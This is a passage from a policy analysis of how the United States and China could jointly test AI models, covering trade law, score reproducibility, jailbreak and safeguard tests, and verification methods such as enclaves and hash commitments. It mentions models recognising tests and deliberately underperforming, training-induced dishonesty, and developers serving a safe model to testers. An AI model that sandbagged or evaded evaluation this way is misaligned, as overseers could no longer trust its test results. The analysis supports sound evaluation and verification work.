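These rules are hard to apply to AI models, however, because trade law treats goods and services differently. National treatment applies to all goods, but to services only in the sectors each country has listed and with any conditions it attached. A chatbot used online is probably a service, while a robot with a model inside it is a good. WTO members have never agreed on how to classify downloaded software, and open weights are even harder to classify because the developer often gives them away.

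Countries also wrote most of their service commitments before modern AI existed. Old commitments can cover new technology. In 2009, the Appellate Body ruled that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included music sold online, although China argued that it had meant only physical recordings. It is much less certain whether a commitment to open the market for data processing includes a model used to negotiate contracts.

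Another large gap in the ordinary national-treatment rules is that they don't apply when a government buys something for its own use. A separate WTO agreement covers many such purchases, but China, which applied to join in 2007, is still not a party. The House chairs' proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would therefore be fairly safe under trade law. A ban covering private power companies would be easier to challenge, although the United States could still invoke the security exception.

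### Mutual recognition

National treatment would still let China apply its own tests to an American model, as long as Chinese models faced the same tests. Mutual recognition, which Zhang Yue has proposed for AI, would remove some of the duplicate testing.

Mutual recognition can take a modest or an ambitious form. In the modest form, an American laboratory tests a product against Chinese rules and China accepts the report. In the ambitious form, China accepts a product because it meets American rules. Both could help with a narrow problem such as agent hijacking, but they would make little sense for political speech, on which the two countries' tests already conflict.

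Experience with ordinary products suggests that mutual recognition of AI safety tests would be slow to take effect. The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered drug factory inspections, but American regulators did not start relying on European inspections until 2017. Both sides were allies with experienced inspectors, and a drug factory is easier to inspect than a model whose developer can change it overnight.

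Mutual recognition has worked better for software under the Common Criteria arrangement, but members generally have to accept each other's certificates only up to a fairly basic level of testing. They can also refuse recognition for national security reasons, an exception that would cover AI testing for the most serious dangers.

Recognising an ally's test results could also create obligations to rivals. Under the WTO's services agreement, a country that recognises another's licences or certificates must give other members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve recognition too. If the United States formally accepted British test reports for AI services, China could ask for the chance to prove that Chinese laboratories were just as good. The United States could refuse recognition if they were not, but it would need evidence about the laboratories beyond their nationality.

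For now, American and Chinese regulators have very little of each other's testing to recognise. California requires companies to write their own plans, Illinois will require an audit of compliance, and China requires a filing that is mostly about content. None of these produces a certificate that a regulator in another country could use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Before recognising each other's results, the two governments would need a test for one shared danger and some evidence that laboratories in both countries could run it competently.

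## Would two countries' tests give the same answer?

Two countries' tests would probably not give the same answer at first. Testers from friendly governments have got quite different scores for the same model, and they had to look at each other's code and records to find out why. American and Chinese testers would face the same technical problems with much less access to each other's work.

### Three institutes, one model

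The American, British and Singaporean pilot of November 2024 was the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. All three teams gave Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples before each question. The model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

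The 6.5-point gap between the American and Singaporean scores was too large for luck to explain. With about 1,300 problems in the set, it was nearly seven standard errors, or roughly seven times the gap that luck alone would typically produce. The teams shared their code and the model's answers, and found two procedural causes. They had allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer from that text differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

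In a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the scores differed because the testers put different amounts of effort into prompting the model. It scored 73.3 for the British team, which showed it no examples, 77.5 for the Singaporean team, which showed it four, and 82.7 for the American team, which told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake. The American score is closer to the most the model could do, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get, and two governments would have to decide which of these they wanted to measure.

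These scores are now out of date, and the institutes knew at the time that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy. They used them anyway to check their own methods. American and Chinese testers could begin the same way, with a test so harmless that neither side would mind sharing its code.

### Languages and graders

The network's second exercise tested whether safeguards still work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it and presented it in Paris in February 2025, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The testers sent requests about crime, privacy and copyright, along with jailbreaks, to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and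 Gemma 2, in ten languages. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

An AI model graded the answers first, and people who spoke the language then checked them. The AI and human graders disagreed on 10.6% of answers in Mandarin and 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer. One request was about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned possible legal problems but explained what the test would need. The AI grader passed this answer, but the human grader failed it.

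The human graders' judgments also depended on local law. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that one copyright question no longer tested anything, because T. S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. American and Chinese law differ on much more than copyright terms, so graders in the two countries would need written rules for questions that depend on local law.

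In its third exercise, published in July 2025, the network moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents each attempted 156 tasks, involving fraud or leaks of private information, in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks and the other in 14% to 35%.

The AI graders had more trouble grading agents. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin both were stricter. If an American institute tested in English, a Chinese one tested in Mandarin and both used the same AI grader, identical behaviour could look safe in one report and unsafe in the other.

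British, Australian and EU testers also ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking tasks, ten times each, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could process barely helped. More randomness in the answers lowered one model's score but not the other's. The testers' choice of task set had by far the largest effect. These results suggest that two countries don't have to agree on every detail. But the testers could not have known beforehand which details would matter, and a stronger model might respond differently.

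### A network without China

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in late 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the British institute, said in a statement from DSIT, the British technology ministry, that the approach to evaluating AI "has to be global too". But China is still not a member. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists the same ten members as in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

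Neither China nor the network appears to have publicly explained why China is not a member. The network grew out of a statement that the United States and some of its allies and partners signed in Seoul in May 2024, and China did not sign it. China also had no counterpart institute when the network began work that November. It has had one, CnAISDA, since February 2025, so the remaining obstacle is probably political.

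The United States has also done less joint testing through the network than its membership suggests. It took part in the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the United States attended the July 2025 meeting where the network released the third exercise, and CAISI had written the version of one hacking test that the others used. Britain and Singapore now have more practice at reconciling results with foreign colleagues, and could be useful advisers to both rivals.

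The network has not published a fourth exercise, as far as the public record shows. Its main product since the third is a guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Anyone can download it, including Chinese testers. But it covers only automated tests of models, mostly of what they can do. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and how likely a model is to misbehave, which are among the tests Washington and Beijing would most want to compare. UK AISI expects the next round of guidance to focus particularly on agents.

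### When is a gap just luck?

Suppose an American institute finds that a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and a Chinese institute finds that it completes 40 of 100. If each institute chose its own tasks and the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in seven, so neither institute should accuse the other of bad testing. If they got the same percentages on 400 tasks each, the standard error would fall to 3.4 points and the gap would be about three standard errors. Luck would produce that only about once in 350 times.

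If both institutes used the same 100 tasks, they could learn more by comparing results task by task. Suppose the model solved 28 tasks for both institutes, 2 more only for the Americans and 12 more only for the Chinese. The totals are still 30 and 40. If only luck separated the two institutes, the 14 tasks with different results should split fairly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only slightly more than 1% of the time. So the gap would probably be real, even with only 100 tasks.

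However, adding more tasks cannot show what caused a gap in scores. The maths scores in 2024 differed by far more than chance would explain, and the cause was in the testers' programs.

The scoring rule can matter even more. If a model has a 30% chance of completing any task on any attempt, an institute that averages its attempts will report a score of about 30%. One that gives credit when at least one of five attempts works will report about 83%, since 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83. Both kinds of rule are in use. The network's hacking testers mainly reported averages, while Shanghai AI Laboratory counts the best of five attempts in its own hacking tests.

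### Rival companies test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Relations between the companies were strained. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. For the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards they run outside the models.

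Each company used its own tests, so the exercise did not show whether two testers would get the same score. It did show how a test can reflect where it was developed. OpenAI (2025) tried to make Anthropic's Claude models disobey their instructions, using conversations that red-teamers had written to defeat OpenAI's own models. Claude resisted them very well, but attacks tailored to Claude might have worked much better. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as OpenAI's o3 after OpenAI allowed for its AI grader's mistakes.

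The companies' results also depended on what they counted as a good answer. In OpenAI's test of whether models make things up, Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. A tester who penalises refusals could rank the models in the opposite order from one who penalises mistakes. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that the two companies did agree that models that reason before answering generally resisted misuse better than ordinary chat models.

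In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn relayed some of the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* ("Report: OpenAI and Anthropic are in talks to stress-test each other"). The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Neither company has publicly confirmed signing it.

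These terms are cautious, since they cover only models that paying customers can already use, but the companies still brought in lawyers to negotiate them. No court could enforce a similar contract between the United States and China, so the two countries have good reason to start with an open-weight model and no contract.

### What Chinese laboratories have found

Chinese laboratories already test for many of the dangers that worry Western ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, models that copy themselves, and collusion between agents. The tests were based on a framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for each risk. No model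 was in the red zone for any risk, and all were in the green zone for cyberattacks.

That same month, July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution, and added safeguards. OpenAI's "high" level and Shanghai's red line are different thresholds, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other, so the two conclusions do not necessarily contradict each other.

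The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how its results compare with Western ones. It covers 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. The researchers updated the tests for five of the original seven dangers, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, they built 32 simulated targets, some with up-to-date defences, and scored each model from 0 to 1.

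Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335 and GPT-5.2 second with 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. This fits CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, which found that the best American model was better at cyber tasks. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored below three Chinese models, and xAI's Grok 4 came last with 0.012. Grok's low score could mean that it was bad at hacking, refused the tasks or could not use the tools.

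CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation and the Shanghai update had no model in common, so it is hard to conclude more than that their rankings agree at the top. The Shanghai report's text and table also conflict. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a defended target, but their table credits Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 with one such target each. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, which would still put them first and second. Anyone with the test logs could quickly check which version is correct.

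Other Chinese results are closer to Western ones. In early 2025 Western researchers found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it misbehave much more widely. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest about other subjects when only 1% to 5% of their training examples were bad. But the two sides do not always test for the same dangers. For example, the Shanghai team measures persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in April 2025 from the potentially catastrophic dangers it tracks.

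China does not have a single testing method either. In February 2026 a group led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published its own set of tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In November Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, published guidance on managing the risks of open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). American methods vary just as much, so each government would have to settle on a method at home before the two could agree on one.

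The Shanghai team and the network's hacking testers used one test in common, Cybench, which is a set of 40 hacking challenges that American researchers published in 2024. It is now largely too easy for the leading models, but it could still serve the same purpose as the maths problems did in 2024. If an American and a Chinese team could not get matching Cybench scores for the same open-weight model, they would not be ready for harder tests.

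### What a shared threshold would have to specify

Suppose the two governments agreed that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes at least 30% of a set of 400 hacking tasks. Most of the test would still be unspecified.

The two governments would first have to agree on which version of the model to test and how testers should run it. NAAIMES warns that companies hosting the same model can offer it with materially different abilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. The governments would also have to agree on whether the safeguards are on or off, and they should normally be off in a test of what a model can do.

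The agreement would need to set the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the computing budget. Later British work cited by NAAIMES found that larger budgets raise success rates in hacking tests, so the reassuring result from July 2025 may not hold for newer models. The two sides would also need common grading rules, and people would need to check a sample of any AI grader's decisions in both English and Chinese.

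Preparation is harder to standardise. Good testers improve their instructions by trying them out, but if they do this on the tasks that count, they can end up fitting the instructions to the exam. NAAIMES therefore suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for practice, as a starting point, and reporting results only on the rest. With 400 tasks, that would leave just 80 to 120 for the final score, and a gap of 10 points could easily be luck again. To keep 400 for the final score, the governments would need at least 1,300 tasks in total, unless they set aside a smaller share for practice. (NAAIMES accepts a smaller share when the set is very large.)

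The two countries would also need a rule for results close to the threshold. If the threshold is 30%, a model that completes 27% of 400 tasks appears to be below it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 31%. A cautious rule would require the whole interval to be below 30%. Even that rule would fail if a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

Finally, the governments would have to decide which score to use when the two institutes disagree. They should use the higher score rather than the average, provided that the logs show the model really completed the tasks and did not, for instance, find the answers online. If one team gets the model to complete 40% of the tasks and the other only 30%, the first team has shown that the model can do more, while the second may not have tried hard enough. Averaging would also let an institute that wanted a domestic model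 to pass bring the result down by testing it lazily.

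## Can models be tested jointly without giving away secrets?

The United States and China could test an open-weight model together today and reveal very little, and they could safely share many of their methods. Closed models are much harder to test without revealing secrets. Engineers have built systems that let a tester query a model without seeing its weights, but so far these have worked between organisations that broadly trusted each other, and a determined government could probably break them. Joint testing also cannot cover a model that its owner keeps hidden.

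### What each exchange gives away

A developer who has seen the test questions can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, which raises its score without making it more capable. In 2024, researchers at the American company Scale AI wrote new school maths problems in the style of a popular public set, and some models scored several points lower on the new ones. Questions about weapons can also be harmful in themselves. A good question about growing a dangerous virus shows which step the testers think is hard, and the marking scheme may explain how to do that step.

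Methods for drawing out a model's full ability may be even more useful to a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction helps testers, but it also improved performance on many other tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models. A newer method of this kind could give a competitor a better model without new chips.

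An overall score on a closed model mainly shows how far ahead its developer is, and companies often publish such scores anyway, but the records behind the score reveal much more. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how British testers look for vulnerabilities in American companies' systems to help strengthen them. A hostile government could use the same findings to get past the safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts might also contain hazardous information, and suggests redacting them or restricting who reads the riskiest reports.

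Model weights are the most sensitive secret, because anyone who copies them can keep the model permanently. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so companies have a strong commercial reason to guard the weights, apart from any national security concern.

From the lowest risk to the highest, the forms of exchange rank roughly as follows.

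| What one side shares | What a rival could gain | Risk | Safe with an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, statistics, advice on sealing off test computers | Better tests and fewer accidents | Very low | Yes |
| Harmless questions, such as school maths | Questions to train on | Low | Yes, if both sides treat them as used up afterwards |
| Scores on an open-weight model | Some idea of the testers' skill | Low | Yes |
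| Overall scores on a closed model | An estimate of the lead | Moderate | Only scores the company would publish |
| Questions about weapons or hacking | Hints, and a target to aim at | High | No |
| Methods for drawing out full ability | A stronger model | High | Only those already public |
| Transcripts and working attacks on a closed model | Ways past its safeguards | Very high | Only to warn of an urgent flaw |
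| Weights of a closed model | The model itself | Extreme | No |

The top row has a good precedent. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and the United States was safer if Soviet bombs had them too. Advice on keeping an agent inside its test computer has both advantages.

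### What the research recommends

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation might make the world's most advanced AI more capable, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets such as weak points in national infrastructure, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judged four areas of work against these risks: research on verification (ways of checking claims about AI), shared protocols such as incident-reporting standards, shared infrastructure, and evaluations. They concluded that verification research and protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals.

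They reason that protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, while many verification methods only confirm a claim and reveal nothing new. These are the judgements of 22 authors, none at a Chinese institution, and no experiment backs them. The judgements still support Bessent's suggestion, since best practices for testing are a kind of protocol. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that Shanghai AI Laboratory already shares evaluation methods with American and British testers, so both sides would probably learn little from exchanging the basics.

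However, protocols become more sensitive as they become more precise. The two sides must agree on instructions to get comparable scores, but a leading country would want to withhold the best instructions. They could agree on a basic setup for joint tests and keep their best methods for their own tests.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed proposals for how states could check each other's claims, consulted experts and estimated how soon each method could be ready. In their view, a trustworthy test must use the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure what it is meant to measure. They think researchers have nearly solved the first two problems in theory, at least for basic tests, but expect the third to take much longer.

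In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more doubtful about the hardware. They identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They interviewed 18 experts and looked on paper for ways to defeat each method. They conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement, but that the security features in current AI chips are unlikely to withstand an attack by a capable state. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some monitoring devices could be fitted to existing chips instead, but these also have unsolved problems, so Baker and colleagues suggest combining several methods.

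The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements. The think tank IAPS, whose staff contributed to the paper, says it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. That seems the right approach for the United States and China, because a verification method that works only when both sides behave well adds little to their promises.

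### Hidden questions and digital seals

The simplest way to protect test questions is for each government to send its own to an outside organisation, which would check them, run the test and report only the score. Neither government would see the other's questions. The industry consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute already keep some of their test questions secret.

A score on secret questions is good evidence that the model did not simply memorise the answers, but only if the third party is independent. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI, which had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath test, had access to most of the problems and solutions. The two had agreed that OpenAI would not train on them, but outsiders had to take this on trust. The questions can also leak during the test. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can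 record every question, so the tester can safely use each one only once.

A cryptographic commitment solves a different problem, which is that either side might change something after seeing the result. It works like a sealed envelope:

1. The tester puts the questions, the marking scheme and a long random number into one file.
2. A hash function, a standard calculation, turns the file into a short fingerprint, which the tester publishes. The random number stops a rival from guessing likely questions and checking the guesses against the fingerprint.
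3. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model in the same way, and the test goes ahead.
4. Afterwards either side can open its file to an inspector, who recalculates the fingerprint. If anyone has changed even one character, the two will not match.

This technology is old and reliable, and software companies routinely publish fingerprints so that customers can check their downloads. The tester doesn't have to reveal the whole test either. It can make a separate fingerprint for each of 1,000 questions and let the inspector open 50 at random. If 5% of the questions break the agreed rules, perhaps because they are designed to extract trade secrets, the inspector has about a 93% chance of finding at least one. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the same, not that the questions were good or that the company uses the model it sealed.

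### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to look inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test around one:

1. The enclave starts up with software that both sides have inspected, and the chip signs a statement confirming which software it is running.
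2. The developer and the tester check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
3. The enclave unlocks both, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a second statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it.
5. When people use the model later, another enclave can confirm that its fingerprint matches the tested one.

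Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small version of Llama 3.1 and 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. It worked, but it was slow and expensive. The enclave, which had no graphics chip, produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The model scored 51.4% on general knowledge in the enclave, compared with 58.9% outside it, partly because the researchers had compressed it to fit. Such a drop would be a serious flaw in a test of the most a model can do. The researchers expect secure graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost.

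Government testers and AI companies have also tried secure enclaves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from the privacy software developer OpenMined, describes a small pilot with staff from the British institute and Anthropic, using biology questions and Nvidia's H100 chip. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. In August 2026 OpenMined tested a proprietary model with Google DeepMind, MLCommons, Singapore's institute and the auditing group AVERI. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that this test used secret questions from MLCommons and Singapore. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

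Limiting what leaves the enclave protects the weights very well. A score out of 400 contains about 9 bits, while a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters contains 8 trillion. Even if every bit of every score revealed a bit of the weights, copying the model would take almost 900 billion tests. The limit protects safeguards less well, because a working attack can fit into a paragraph. A tester who sees even one full transcript might learn something useful.

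The larger danger is that someone breaks into the enclave. In October 2025 American researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure processors by tapping the computer's memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a government hosting the test would have. A Chinese institute would also have to trust an American chip company not to have built in a back door, and an American company would have to trust Huawei in the same way. The two sides could run the test on both kinds of chip and compare the results, but then breaking into either enclave would be enough to leak the model.

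Zero-knowledge proofs could replace some of this trust. They let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly while hiding some of the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a language model that comes with proofs that the sealed weights produced its answers. Multiplying an a × n table of numbers by an n × b table normally takes about a × n × b multiplications, but the number of conditions in ZK-DeepSeek's proof grows only with a × n + n × b. If a is 1,000 and both n and b are 7,000, the first expression is 49 billion and the second is 56 million.

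Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model better than the test. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that they satisfy the claim, but the test sequences and the model's design are public. This would suit a harmless test, but nobody should publish questions about weapons to prove a score. Schnabl and colleagues describe earlier proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

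### A neutral host

The two governments could put the test computer in a third country, with guards from both sides and no internet connection. Singapore would be a good candidate because its institute has already taken part in a double-blind test and helped reconcile other countries' scores. No country is publicly known to host such a laboratory for American and Chinese models yet.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples to at least two approved laboratories in different countries, along with control samples whose contents it already knows. Both the United States and China have approved laboratories. The host of a joint AI test could similarly include a model with a known weakness to check that each team was really trying to find weaknesses.

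A neutral host makes it harder for either rival to tamper with the equipment, but the host could still spy on the test or give in to pressure. The host would also need chips, and the United States could block a laboratory in Singapore by refusing an export licence under its November rule. Baker and colleagues add that a third party may take longer to set up than direct checks between two governments and would lack those governments' intelligence services. A national office could instead hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews, which might be a reasonable compromise.

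The usual precedent for a neutral inspector is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the agency's methods offers for AI. The comparison is useful for inspecting buildings and chips but weaker for models. An inspector can find that uranium is missing by weighing a country's stock, but can't detect a copied model this way because copying leaves the original unchanged.

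### The models that nobody submits

A government could submit a safe model for testing but run a more dangerous one. Honest companies can cause a milder version of this problem, because they often change a model between outside testing and release. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the fingerprints of the tested model and the model in use. Even a small repair would break an exact match, so they also propose a secure record of changes that could show whether the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. More simply, testers could repeat some questions through the public service after release. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could try to recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them the safe model.

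Neither check would find a model that the company never releases. The OpenAI model that entered the Australian Medicare service was internal, so a rule covering only public products would have missed it. Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims that a country would have to prove: it has described its declared AI work accurately, that work follows the rules, its known data centres are doing nothing else on a large scale, and it has no large hidden data centres. A country that wanted to cheat would lie about whichever claim was hardest to check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a lie about any of the first three claims but only a 20% chance for the fourth, the whole system would have only about a 20% chance of catching a cheat.

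For known data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the cable to the outside world that would record traffic for both sides to check later. The design is still schematic, and it would presumably reveal less about a model that did all its work inside the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as already usable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

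Finding hidden data centres is the hardest part, and researchers disagree about how hard it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it traced 15.7 million to their owners.

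Training a dangerous model may take far fewer than 10,000 chips. About 2,200 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete GLM-5's main training run (6.8 × 10^24 operations) in three months, using a little over 2 megawatts. Running a finished model takes even fewer chips, since 16 H100s have enough memory for a copy with a trillion 8-bit parameters.

Scher and Thiergart would deal with this by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking could work for new chips, because so few companies can make them, but it wouldn't locate chips that are already hidden. Chinese factories would also have to take part, now that they supply a large share of China's market.

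Baker and colleagues put more hope in people reporting secret projects. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and any member of a similarly large team could expose a secret project. This is less reassuring between rivals, since an engineer who told a foreign government about a secret model could go to prison for espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten seem right that hidden computing is the weakest point, and the problem grows as training becomes more efficient. An agreement to test declared models is still worth having, but neither government should treat it as proof that the other isn't hiding a more dangerous one.

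### Open weights

Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. Both countries can download the same file, compare fingerprints and test it on their own computers, so neither has to trust the other's hardware or reveal its questions to the developer.

If the testers find something dangerous in an openly released model, however, it is usually too late to withdraw it. A company can switch off a closed model or repair it quickly, but it cannot delete copies of an open one from other people's computers. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant to share only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Releasing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem either, because criminals can keep using the old one.

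The best time for a joint test is therefore shortly before a company publishes the weights. Alibaba or Meta, for example, could give the same file to an American and a Chinese institute a month before release. The company would lose little secrecy, since everyone would soon have the model. It could still hold the model back if either institute found a serious danger. Both institutes would get an early look at a competitor's work, and one might leak it, but a leak a month before release would harm the company much less than the theft of a closed model.
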